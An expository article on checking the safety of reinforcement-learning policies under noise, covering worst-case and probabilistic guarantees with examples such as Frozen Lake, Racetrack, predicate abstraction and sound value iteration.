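Without noise, a robot on the 4×4 map can follow the six-move route and reach the goal every time. Under He and colleagues' training noise, the robot slips to each side with probability 0.05, so it has a 5% risk of falling each time it moves from (1,0) or (2,0). Slips sometimes make it repeat these cells and face the risk again, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.885.

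The best policy for this noise level reaches the goal with probability 0.9997. Like the best policy for the standard noise, it relies on slips to move the agent, so it takes more than 800 steps on average. It would almost never reach the goal within the 25 steps that He and colleagues allow, so the preferred policy depends on the time limit as well as the noise. At zero noise, the cautious policy never leaves the start.

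Suppose the short route has five steps beside a cliff and the detour adds four steps. Each extra step has a penalty of 1, and a fall has a penalty of 100. The detour is worthwhile once the probability of falling on the short route exceeds 4%, which happens at a slip probability of about 0.8% per step. Below that level, a policy that minimizes the expected penalty takes the short route.

Learning algorithms differ in whether they take such slips into account. In a well-known example, a robot learns to walk past a cliff while occasionally taking random actions to explore. Q-learning values each action as if the best action will follow it, so the robot learns to walk along the edge. With SARSA, the robot learns to walk farther from it, because SARSA values each action by what the robot actually does next, including its random steps.

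*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get a similar margin from a policy trained without noise. At each step, the policy receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its action choice, which measures how random that choice is. If n actions are safe in a cell, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most ln n. This limit is 1.39 for four safe actions and 1.10 for three, so the largest bonus a safe policy can receive is 0.29α lower beside the cliff, where one of the four actions is unsafe. As α rises, the learned route moves away from the edge.

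When Massiani and colleagues then used only the policy's most likely action in each state, the resulting policies generally withstood more action noise but took longer to reach the target. The evidence for this robustness is experimental, but they did prove that large enough penalties for failure can approximate a strict ban on unsafe states as closely as desired. Their method does not give the probability of falling at a particular noise level.

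### When noise helps

More noise sometimes raises a policy's chance of success. One example is the best policy for the standard 4×4 map, with its actions kept fixed as the slip probability changes. With no slips, it pushes against the left edge forever and never reaches the goal. With a 5% chance of slipping to each side, it reaches the goal with probability 0.997, but with a 1/3 chance to each side, that probability falls to 0.824.

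Noise can also free a robot from a loop, such as when its policy moves right in one cell and left in the next. If noise breaks the loop with probability r on each pass, the robot is still in it after n passes with probability (1 − r)^n, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The robot may then reach the goal, but it may also slip into a hole.

Noise can improve the result of a poor policy, but it cannot improve on the best noise-free policy if misfires only replace the chosen action with another action the policy could have chosen. By the formula at the start of this section, a policy without noise can imitate the noise by picking b at random with the probabilities N(b | s, a). It then gets the same result, so the best probability without noise is at least as high as the best with noise. If noise improves a learned policy, an engineer should look for the fault in the policy. A worst-case criterion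 does not count such improvements, because an adversary can prevent the helpful slip forever, as on the 8×8 map.

### The Racetrack study

A study of Racetrack, a small driving game, shows how these effects appear in trained neural networks. Researchers first presented the study in 2020 and later extended it, and Perspicuous Computing's *Deep Statistical Model Checking* gives an overview of it. In the game, a car drives on a grid from a start line to a goal line. Its state includes its position and velocity, and at each step the policy may change each component of the velocity by at most one. The run ends in a crash if the car hits a wall or leaves the grid.

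In the noisy version, the chosen acceleration fails with probability 20% and the car keeps its current velocity. This "no effect" noise was harmless on Frozen Lake, but here it can cause a crash because the car has momentum. Suppose the car is travelling at three cells per step towards a wall it cannot steer around, with just enough room to stop. It must brake successfully three times in a row, so the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If half of all accelerations fail, the probability is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%.

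The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, using a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of between 20 and 50 for a crash. With larger penalties, the car learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones it learned to crash quickly. The researchers chose the reward to make training work, not to express what they wanted, so they measured the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal separately.

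They estimated these probabilities by statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and bounds the estimate's error at a stated confidence level. Here the error was at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. They made a separate estimate for the car starting at rest in each cell of the track, and coloured a map by the results. On the smallest of three tracks, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells. On the other two it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the map, even though they had picked the networks with the highest returns.

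For a stress test, they raised the failure probability to 50% without retraining the network. They also used probabilistic model checking, which analyzes the whole model instead of sampled runs, to compute the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve from each cell. Comparing the network with this optimum separates unavoidable failures from those due to the network. If the best possible policy reached the goal with probability 0.7 from some cell and the network did so with probability 0.4, the probability of not reaching the goal would be 0.6, of which 0.3 would be unavoidable and 0.3 would be due to the network. On the larger track used for this test, even the best policy could not always reach the goal. But the network matched it only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere, so retraining could have prevented many of the failures.

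*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) takes recorded runs on a small grid and computes the average reward that different actions would have guaranteed in the same circumstances. Better decisions could guarantee far less at the higher noise level. The average was 283 when p, the probability of moving as intended, was 0.9, and −21 when p was 0.4, though results varied widely between runs.

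The maps also showed a problem that the training scores did not. On one track, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes and was highest at the end. The overall probability of reaching the goal also rose, but in an area near the start it fell below 0.25. An engineer who kept the network with the highest average return would therefore have chosen one with a serious weakness in that area.

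The starting position in training also affected what the networks learned. On a ring-shaped track, networks that always started from the starting line happened to find a route along the bottom first and never explored the top. Starting from random cells prevented this. Follow-up work used the same kind of map during training, checking the network at regular intervals and focusing further training on the regions where it did poorly. According to Perspicuous Computing, this significantly improved performance in critical situations.

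The models had millions of states at the original scale and almost 150 million when each cell was divided into 25. The number of simulated runs needed per starting cell barely grew with the size of the map. Each run became longer, though, so the computing time per cell rose roughly in proportion to the map's scale. Partly trained networks needed the most computation because their runs had the most mixed outcomes. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling experiments used about 158,000 hours of processing time in total.

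Racetrack simplifies driving a great deal, with one car whose position and speed are known exactly, no traffic and a constant probability of failure. The study's lasting contribution is its method of comparing a network with the best possible policy, cell by cell and at more than one noise level.

### Training at one noise level and running at another

In later experiments, He and colleagues trained policies on Frozen Lake for 1,000 episodes with 10% sideways slips. They then tested the policies in worlds where the robot also moved opposite to its command with a probability of 0 to 0.3. Policies trained to allow for some error in the transition probabilities did better than ordinary ones in most of these tests.

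He and colleagues also built a five-state model small enough to solve by hand. At the first of three steps, the policy can choose a risky action that may lead to a state with a reward of 1 at each remaining step, or an action that gives a small immediate reward and relies less on reaching that state. They then redirect a fraction f of the transitions into the rewarding state to a state with no reward.

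| First action | Total reward, f = 0 | Total reward, f = 0.61 | Total reward, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1.112 | 0.502 | 0.112 |
| Cautious | 0.624 | 0.502 | 0.424 |

The figures are expected totals when the policy acts optimally in the remaining steps. The gamble is better up to f = 0.61 and worse beyond it. This agrees with the experiment, in which every policy trained for robustness overtook the ordinary one once the disturbance exceeded 0.6. Robustness also reduces the reward when f is low, and at f = 0 the cautious action earns 44% less than the gamble.

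A plan that ignores noise can fail completely. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 36×36 version of Frozen Lake in which holes fill about a third of the cells and the only route to the goal is 123 cells long with 25 turns. With probability 0.3, a slip rotates the commanded acceleration by a quarter turn. An expert controller that plans as if there were no slips follows the shortest path, which passes close to the corners of holes, and it never reached the goal. A standard learning algorithm trained with the slips also had a success rate of 0, because it never reached the goal during training and so received no reward to learn from.

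Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases in which training without noise worked better. They built 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games and added random disturbances to the transition probabilities. One group of agents trained in the disturbed game and another in the original, and both then played the disturbed game. The agents trained without noise scored higher in several variants, including a Pac-Man maze for which they averaged over 500 agents.

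Exploration appears to explain much of the difference. When both groups had explored similar situations, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. They did worse when they had missed situations that the other group had encountered. The type of disturbance may also matter. Bono and colleagues sampled a new disturbance before each game and kept it fixed until the end, so what an agent learned in one disturbed game only partly applied to the next. They measured average reward, and a higher score in Pac-Man doesn't establish a lower probability of being caught.

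For AI agents that use software tools, the noise is often in the instructions and the tools' replies. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that agents trained in clean settings lost much of their improvement when instructions were ambiguous or tools gave imperfect feedback. Training with this noise helped in both noisy and clean tests. The Pac-Man result was the opposite, so the effect of noisy training has to be tested for each task.

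A single test at the expected noise level is weak evidence of how a policy performs at other levels. *CORE-RL* (2026) evaluates fixed policies for a simulated robot at every combination of three levels of action noise and three levels of noise in the observed state, with 10,000 runs per combination. It checks each result against a permitted failure probability of 5%. A grid of tests like this can show the noise levels at which performance starts to collapse, but only for the types of noise it includes.

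### Noise inside the policy

Noise can also disturb the computation that chooses the action. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied policies that run on a quantum circuit. Measuring the circuit produces an action at random, with probabilities π(a | s) that training has adjusted. Hardware errors change these to π′(a | s), and the induced Markov chain then has the transition probabilities

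P(s, s′) = Σ π′(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Hardware noise has an effect like replacing some of the chosen actions, except that the replacement probabilities vary from state to state. Gross computed these probabilities exactly from a model of the circuit with an error after each operation, and used Storm to find the probability of reaching the goal. The table shows the results without hardware noise, next to those of ordinary neural networks trained for the same number of episodes.

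| Task | Quantum policy | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 0.621 | 0.70 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Ski (choosing left or right correctly) | 0.437 | 0.45 |

Gross then added four types of noise. Bit-flip noise, which swaps the values 0 and 1, lowered performance in all three tasks. Depolarizing noise, which pushes the circuit towards complete randomness, lowered performance the most overall. Phase-flip noise, which alters the relation between a quantum state's components without changing how likely each value is, slightly improved the Ski policy. A low level of amplitude damping, in which the circuit loses energy, raised the Ski policy's performance to 27% above the ordinary policy's, but the benefit disappeared as the noise increased.

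In Ski, a small shift towards the right action is enough to produce the gain because it compounds over five steps. Reaching the goal takes five correct choices, and a wrong one usually means a crash. If every wrong choice were a crash, a success probability of 0.437 would correspond to about 85% correct choices, and a probability 27% above 0.45 to about 89%. All the policies were also far from optimal, since Gross did not aim for high performance.

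These probabilities are exact for the assumed noise but only approximate for a real quantum computer, because the model may omit some of the computer's errors, including some that change over time.

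## How is a worst-case guarantee proved?

As on the ledge, a worst-case proof ignores the probabilities and keeps only the set of states that may follow each action a in each state s,

T(s, a) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0}.

The choice among these states becomes nondeterministic, meaning several outcomes are possible and none has a probability attached. We can imagine an adversary picking the outcome at every step.

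A worst-case guarantee can be proved even for a policy that learned from random outcomes. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) consider networks trained on an MDP with rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for harm in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. Their safety check uses the network and the possible outcomes but ignores the probabilities, and it treats the goal only as a state where a run may safely end.

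### Is this policy safe, and could any policy be?

To check one policy, a program can search forwards from the start state, as when building the induced Markov chain. The policy is safe if the search finds no harmful states. The program needs to visit each state only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions the policy can cause.

To find out whether any safe policy exists, the program must also consider actions that this policy would not take. In the version of the calculation that Schmalz and Jain use for this, a fail state still has the value 1, but the value of any other state now includes a choice of action:

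V(s) = min over actions a of max over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′).

The policy picks the action and the adversary picks the outcome. A state is safe, meaning that some safe policy exists from it, if its value is 0, and otherwise it is unsafe. An algorithm can find these values by working backwards, as in the crossing-out of Frozen Lake cells:

1. Mark every fail state.
2. Mark an action in a state if any of its possible outcomes is a marked state.
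3. Mark a state if all of its actions are marked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose a delivery robot is on a landing at the top of a staircase. It can turn back into the hall, where it can wait safely, or cross the landing. Crossing takes it either to a storeroom or to the edge of the stairs, where every action may end in a fall. The algorithm marks the fall, then the edge, then the action "cross". It does not mark the landing, because the robot can still turn back. A policy that crosses the landing is therefore unsafe, even though the landing itself is a safe state.

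Every unmarked state has at least one unmarked action, whose outcomes are all unmarked. A policy that takes only unmarked actions can therefore avoid harm forever. From a marked state, the adversary can always pick an outcome that the algorithm marked in an earlier round, so the run ends in a fail state after finitely many steps. *Games on Graphs* (2024) uses the same round-counting argument to prove that from every position, one side or the other can force a win.

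The algorithm stops at a fixed point, where another round would change nothing. The equation for V has other solutions, such as the value 1 everywhere, so the result depends on the starting values. Jain and colleagues show that starting from 0 leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one. The probabilities on Frozen Lake were the smallest solution of their equation for a similar reason.

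The running time is proportional to the number of transitions, because each state enters the marked set only once. The 8×8 Frozen Lake map has at most 64 states × 4 actions × 3 outcomes = 768 transitions. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same linear bound for games on graphs, where researchers call the marked set an attractor. Run-time shields, discussed under "Can one policy satisfy both criteria?", can use the marks to block actions.

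### Finding the decision that caused the harm

Jain and colleagues built a testing pipeline that traces harm back to particular decisions. It first searches for runs of the policy that end in harm. A decent policy seldom fails when outcomes are uniformly random, so the pipeline favours outcomes that seem to bring the run closer to a fail state. For each state on a harmful run, it then searches for a proof that another policy could have stayed safe. Finally, it looks for faults, which are decisions that may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

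If a car accelerates towards a wall and crashes, a different policy could have avoided the harm from any earlier safe state, perhaps including the corner the car turned 27 steps before. Jain and colleagues call each of these states a bug. The fault is the decision after which no policy could be certain of avoiding the crash. A state in which another object may hit the car whatever the car does is not a bug, because no policy could rule out the harm.

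A harmful run that starts in a safe state must contain a fault, since at some point an unsafe state follows a safe one. The pipeline's search algorithm, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86% of test cases, and usually exactly one. In the other cases, either the run started in an unsafe state or the search left some states undecided. Jain and colleagues also looked for repairs that change at most one decision per run, but these were not enough for a considerable fraction of the bugs. One reason is that a safe policy often loops, and a changed decision inside the loop is repeated each time through.

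TarjanSafe picks an action, examines each of its outcomes in the same way, and tries another action if it finds an unsafe outcome. When it returns to a state it is still examining, it provisionally accepts the loop. It cannot record the states on the loop as safe until it has finished examining the state where it entered the loop. Until then, it may re-examine a state each time a different path leads there.

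Schmalz and Jain constructed a problem in which this repetition takes exponential time. It has d layers of two states. Each state has one action, which may lead to either state in the next layer. The last layer leads to a final state, which leads back to the start. The problem has 2d + 2 states and no fail states, but TarjanSafe follows all 2^d paths. With 30 layers, that is more than a billion paths through 62 states.

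The backward marking algorithm avoids this problem but must first list all the fail states, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem description. On Schmalz and Jain's test problems, which have up to 80 integer variables with values up to 70, the algorithm ran out of memory while listing these states. A version that stored whole sets of states in compressed form ran out of memory after a few rounds of marking.

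Their remedy is an algorithm called iPI, for improved policy iteration. It guesses a policy and follows it through all its possible outcomes. When every action in a state may lead to a state already known to be unsafe, iPI permanently marks that state as unsafe too and looks for a way around it. It repeats this process until a pass meets no unsafe state or the start state is found to be unsafe. Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of states.

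| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | states reached by the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| Backward marking | number of fail states | number of transitions |
| iPI | states reached by the smallest safe policy | transitions × states |

Schmalz and Jain tested iPI with a limit of 15 minutes per problem, and it decided almost every case within a second. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on Jain and colleagues' problems. They also added a problem based on Flappy Bird, in which a bird must circle a track forever without hitting an obstacle. On this problem, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe at proving safe states safe. The two were about equal on unsafe states, because a search can stop once it proves that the start is unsafe.

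These speeds are partly due to the weak safety requirement, which a truck can meet by driving back and forth forever. Both algorithms often found a loop that avoided the fail states.

### Grouping states for a neural policy

Forward search becomes impractical when a neural policy can reach too many states to list. The alternative is an abstraction, a smaller model that groups states together and includes every behaviour of the original and possibly some others. If the abstraction cannot reach a harmful state, the policy cannot either.

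Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction, a method of this kind for neural networks, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. A predicate is a simple condition on the state, such as x ≥ 98. States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one abstract state. The 2022 version relied on people to choose the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated that choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

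Suppose a robot moves along cells numbered 0 to 100, starting at 0, with a drop from cell 98 onwards. "Forward" moves it one cell, or two if it slides, and "back" moves it back one cell. The network outputs "forward" in cells 0 to 79, "back" in cells 80 to 94, and, because of a flaw in its training, "forward" again from cell 95.

The program starts with the predicate x ≥ 98, which gives two abstract states: cells 0 to 97, and the drop. It then looks for transitions between them using a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of constraints. The solver searches for a cell from 0 to 97 where the network chooses "forward" and the robot may end up in the drop. It finds cell 96, so the abstraction includes a transition from the first state to the drop.

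The result is a spurious counterexample in which the robot starts in the first group and reaches the drop in one move. One move from cell 0 actually takes the robot no further than cell 2. The counterexample arises only because cells 0 and 96 are in the same group.

Refinement removes such counterexamples by adding predicates. A slide ends in the drop only if x ≥ 96 beforehand, so the program adds x ≥ 96 and rebuilds the abstraction. A two-move counterexample remains because the network moves the robot forward in cell 95. The program repeats the refinement for the previous move, adding x ≥ 94. The robot can leave cells 0 to 93 only by going forward from cell 92 or 93, but the network moves it back in both. The drop is therefore unreachable, and the proof needs only four abstract states.

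A counterexample whose moves do fit together can still be spurious if the network chooses a different action somewhere along the way. The program compares the state where this happens with another state in the same group where the network does choose the required action, and adds a predicate that separates them. For example, if the run reaches cell 85 and the network makes the required choice only in cell 95, the new predicate is x < 95.

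Each solver call concerns a single decision, so its constraints contain only one copy of the network. Checking a whole run at once would require a copy for every step. The refinement always finishes, because there are finitely many states and each round splits at least one group, but it can take too long in practice.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the 2023 version on 27 policies for stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. In the block and tile problems, moves could fail at random during training, and the verification treated these failures as nondeterministic. With a limit of 12 hours per policy, the program proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The safety proofs took from 9 seconds to almost 12 hours. A general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, found some of the unsafe policies faster but did not prove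 any policy safe.

These are very small networks, and the program began to struggle at around 80 predicates. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the approach also requires access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. (A 2026 extension by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, restores the probabilities, as described under "How is the probability of harm computed or bounded?")

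### Continuous systems with bounded disturbances

An aircraft's position and speed vary continuously, so a program cannot list its states. It can instead follow a whole region of states at once. Let the next state be

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k),

where π is the policy and w_k is a disturbance, such as a gust or an error in carrying out the action. The disturbance may take any value in a bounded set W. If R_k is the set of states the system may be in after k steps, then

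R_{k+1} = {f(x, π(x), w) : x in R_k, w in W}.

The policy is safe for N steps if none of the sets R_0 to R_N contains an unsafe state.

Computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes. Tools therefore enclose each set in a simpler shape, such as a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a basic procedure for systems without disturbances. For all states in the current box, the tool computes limits on each coordinate of the next state. These limits define the next box, and the tool repeats the calculation. If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the steps computed. If one does, either the policy is unsafe or the box is too large.

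Part of the growth in these boxes is real, because disturbances accumulate. For linear feedback, *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) encloses the reachable set by adding up the effects of all earlier disturbances. For example, suppose a vehicle's distance from its lane centre starts at 0 and follows x_{k+1} = a·x_k + w_k, where each disturbance w_k is at most δ in size. If a = 0.9, the controller removes a tenth of the distance at each step, and the distance never exceeds 10δ. After 50 steps, it can reach 50δ if a = 1 and about 1,164δ if a = 1.1.

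The enclosure adds further growth. Suppose the states form a square and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. The next step then rotates the whole box, including corners the system could never reach. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

Ignoring the connection between state and action also loosens the bounds. If the state x lies between −1 and 1 and the policy applies the correction u = −0.5x, the next state, x + u, lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that uses only the range of u, from −0.5 to 0.5, must allow for x + u anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. The controller halves the error at each step, but the computed bound grows by half. After ten steps, the bound is about 58 instead of 0.001. Tools such as alpha-beta-CROWN reduce this problem by bounding the policy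 and the physics as a single calculation.

Analysing several steps together gives tighter bounds. In the rotation example, eight steps make a full turn, so analysing all eight at once returns the original square. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic analysis, and calls analysing one step at a time concrete analysis. It identifies scalability as the main difficulty of symbolic analysis. One cause, according to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), is that the description of the exact set grows with the number of neurons that may be either active or inactive within it, and that number depends on the length of the horizon. That paper's method can therefore limit the complexity of the description, but this makes the set looser.

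Another remedy is to split the starting region and analyse each part separately. Halving every side of a six-dimensional box gives 64 smaller boxes, and halving them again gives 4,096. Marzari and colleagues say this need for splitting limits how far such methods scale. Developers compare their closed-loop tools in a friendly competition, most recently in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026).

A sequence of N boxes gives no guarantee after step N. For an unlimited horizon, the tool needs a region that contains no unsafe states and that the system cannot leave under any disturbance in W. When a = 0.9, the interval from −10δ to 10δ is such a region. It serves the same purpose as the unmarked states in the backward marking algorithm.

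### What the guarantee depends on

A worst-case guarantee requires neither accurate probabilities nor independent misfires. The adversary can repeat the same misfire at every step, so a proof that allows for a motor failing to execute any command also covers a motor that has failed permanently.

The proof depends on a complete list of possible outcomes. In the example of the robot near a drop, the proof allows for slides of up to two cells. If the floor is icier than expected and the robot can slide 16 cells, it may go from cell 79 to cell 95, where the network drives it forwards into the drop. The network always had this flaw, but the proof relied on the robot never reaching cell 95.

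Unbounded noise makes a worst-case guarantee impossible. Gaussian noise, for example, has no largest possible value, so if it acts on every coordinate of the state, the system can reach any unsafe region in a single step. Suppose such noise moves a robot parked ten standard deviations from a drop. Staying parked fails the worst-case check, even though the robot's chance of falling on the next step is less than 1 in 10^23. Every other policy fails too, so the check can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

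The usual solution is to cut the noise off at some maximum. This is often realistic, since a motor has a maximum force, but the choice of maximum matters. The table uses the vehicle with a = 0.9 and noise with standard deviation σ.

| Largest disturbance allowed | Guaranteed limit on the error | Chance of a larger disturbance within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 30σ | 93% |
| 4σ | 40σ | 6% |
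| 5σ | 50σ | 0.06% |
| 6σ | 60σ | 0.0002% |

If the lane is wide enough for an error of 50σ, the vehicle leaves it within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.06%. The worst-case proof thus gives a threshold guarantee, which depends on the noise distribution. This guarantee is very cautious, because the standard deviation of the vehicle's error never exceeds about 2.3σ and an error near 50σ would require many extreme disturbances in the same direction.

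Even with bounded outcomes, the criterion can reject every useful policy, as it did on the small Frozen Lake map. The Racetrack car from earlier approaches a wall at three cells per step and has to brake three times. If any brake command may fail, the adversary can make all of them fail, so no distance from the wall is safe and only a car that never sets off towards it passes the check.

Defenders of worst-case verification reply that its guarantees always assume a stated set of disturbances, which need not include every imaginable one. For the car, an engineer could allow at most k brake failures and track the number remaining as part of the state. Without failures, the car needs 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells to stop. Each failure adds at most three cells, so 3 + 3k cells are enough for k failures, or nine cells for two. If each command fails independently with probability 0.2, about 6% of stops involve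 more than two failures, and the nine-cell guarantee does not apply to them.

A worst-case proof cannot justify its choice of disturbances. That takes evidence about the machine and its surroundings, such as measurements of how its brakes fail. A policy that is safe for one set of disturbances is also safe for every smaller set, so a policy that is unsafe for one set is unsafe for every larger set. The collisions that Bak and Tran found for the ACAS Xu networks are convincing because allowing for sensor errors or late turns as well could not have removed any of them. A proof of safety that left out those errors and late turns would have been much weaker evidence about a real aircraft.

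## How is the probability of harm computed or bounded?

An average-case guarantee depends on the transition probabilities, which a worst-case proof doesn't use. If a computer can list every state that a policy may reach, it can calculate the probability of harm almost exactly. When there are too many states to list, or the state varies continuously, it can still prove an upper bound on that probability, though the bound may be loose.

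### From a policy to a set of equations

The calculation starts from the induced Markov chain. Many trained policies choose actions at random, in which case the chain's transition probabilities are averages over the possible actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an example in which a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

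Let x(s) be the probability of ever entering an unsafe state from state s. Three rules determine it:

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state.
- x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) for every other state.

The reachability equations are linear because, unlike the Bellman equation they resemble, they contain no maximum: the policy has already fixed every action.

Suppose a cart is driving to a loading bay over a partly icy floor. At each step of normal driving, it arrives with probability 0.5, keeps driving with probability 0.4 and starts to skid with probability 0.1. From a skid, it recovers with probability 0.7 and crashes with probability 0.3. If d and k are the probabilities of a crash from driving and from skidding, then

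d = 0.4d + 0.1k and k = 0.7d + 0.3.

The solution is d = 3/53, or about 0.057, and k = 18/53, or about 0.340.

For chains with millions of states, model checkers usually solve the equations by value iteration. The program sets x to 1 in the unsafe states and to 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculates the left side of each equation from the current values on the right. For the cart, the first five rounds give d = 0, 0.030, 0.042, 0.049 and 0.053. After n rounds, each value is exactly the probability of harm within n steps, apart from rounding error.

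Building the chain can take much longer than solving it. Gross and Spieker checked a policy for moving among obstacles and found a 0.84 probability of collision within 100 steps. The chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the check took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. When they kept only the policy's most likely action in each state, the chain shrank to 625 states and the check took 1.5 seconds. The answer was still 0.84, but this shortcut is unsafe in general, because an action that the policy seldom takes may cause harm.

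How well this method scales depends heavily on the number of states but little on the size of the neural network, because the program only runs the network to get its actions. The method requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

### Stopping too soon

For an unlimited horizon, value iteration approaches the answer but may never reach it exactly, so the program needs a stopping rule. The traditional rule is to stop when a round changes every value by less than a chosen tolerance, but the result can still be badly wrong.

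Value iteration can greatly underestimate the probability of harm if it stops as soon as the value changes little between rounds. Suppose a security robot patrols a building. Each patrol ends in a crash with probability 0.0000005 and in the robot's retirement with the same probability. Otherwise the robot starts another patrol. The robot eventually crashes or retires, and both are equally likely, so the probability of a crash is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0000005 after one round. If the program stops when the change is below 0.000001, it stops there, with an answer a million times too low, and the policy wrongly passes a safety limit of 0.001. If the program instead stops when the relative change is below 0.000001, it returns about 0.25, which is still only half the true probability.

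*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) demonstrated the error in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP where the highest probability of reaching a goal is 0.75, both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of one in a million. Tightening the tolerance to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497, but no tolerance guarantees a particular accuracy. Since value iteration approaches the true value from below, stopping early underestimates the probability of harm.

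Interval iteration solves this problem by calculating an upper bound as well. It runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1, and stops only when the two bounds are close together. For the cart, five rounds give a lower bound of 0.053 and an upper bound of 0.093. For the patrol robot, one round gives 0.0000005 and 0.9999995, so the calculation is far from finished.

This guarantee can be expensive. The patrol robot needs about 13 million rounds to get within one in a million of the answer, and Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP needed about 300,000. Their own method, sound value iteration, reduces the work by tracking two probabilities for each undecided state s: h(s), the probability of harm within n steps, and r(s), the probability that the run is still undecided after n steps. They prove that the total probability of harm from a state lies between

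h + r · min h(s)/(1 − r(s)) and h + r · max h(s)/(1 − r(s)),

where the minimum and maximum range over all undecided states. The fraction h(s)/(1 − r(s)) is the share of harmful runs among those already decided. For the patrol robot, this share is 0.5 after a single round, so both bounds equal 0.5 immediately. On a large set of benchmarks, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

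Iterating from above can get stuck above the true value when the program also searches for the best policy. On the 4×4 Frozen Lake map, a robot can stay in the top row forever by heading up, so those cells would keep the value 1. Model checkers avoid this by merging each such group of states into one state whose only actions lead out of the group.

*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that until a few years earlier, every model checker relied on a best-effort stopping rule without guarantees. Even a correct method can be described or coded incorrectly. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that matters on only one of 78 benchmark models. Rounding errors can also change an answer from "no"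 to "yes". Kohlen and colleagues therefore wrote a machine-checked proof that covers interval iteration from the mathematics down to the low-level code. The code rounds in the direction that keeps the bounds valid, and it runs about as fast as existing tools.

### Checking a requirement in PCTL

A PCTL formula determines which states get the fixed values 1 and 0. For a formula of the form "φ until ψ", every state where ψ holds gets the value 1. A state gets the value 0 if neither φ nor ψ holds there, or if no permitted path leads from it to ψ. The remaining states follow the same averaging equation as before.

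Gross uses this form for a taxi that must never risk stranding a passenger:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2).

In words, the taxi must complete two jobs with probability 1, and until then it must never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. A full tank holds ten units, and the taxi has to refuel at least twice. A state with a passenger and three units of fuel gets the value 0, even if the taxi could still finish both jobs from there. (Calculations of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance and platelet supplies appear under "What has each criterion shown in aviation, driving and medicine?")

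### Accuracy as a stand-in for safety

In experiments from November 2026, Gross used model checking to evaluate small policy networks that language models had written without any training of the networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro received a formal model of the task and the requirement, and wrote every network weight as a number in their answer.

A few neurons can encode a rule exactly. For whole numbers f and c, the expression max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c) equals 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can use this to test whether a taxi has at least four units of fuel, and a neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests.

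Each language model made three attempts at each of three tasks: Frozen Lake, the taxi with two jobs, and a simple stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network's probability of success was within 0.0001 of the highest that any policy can achieve.

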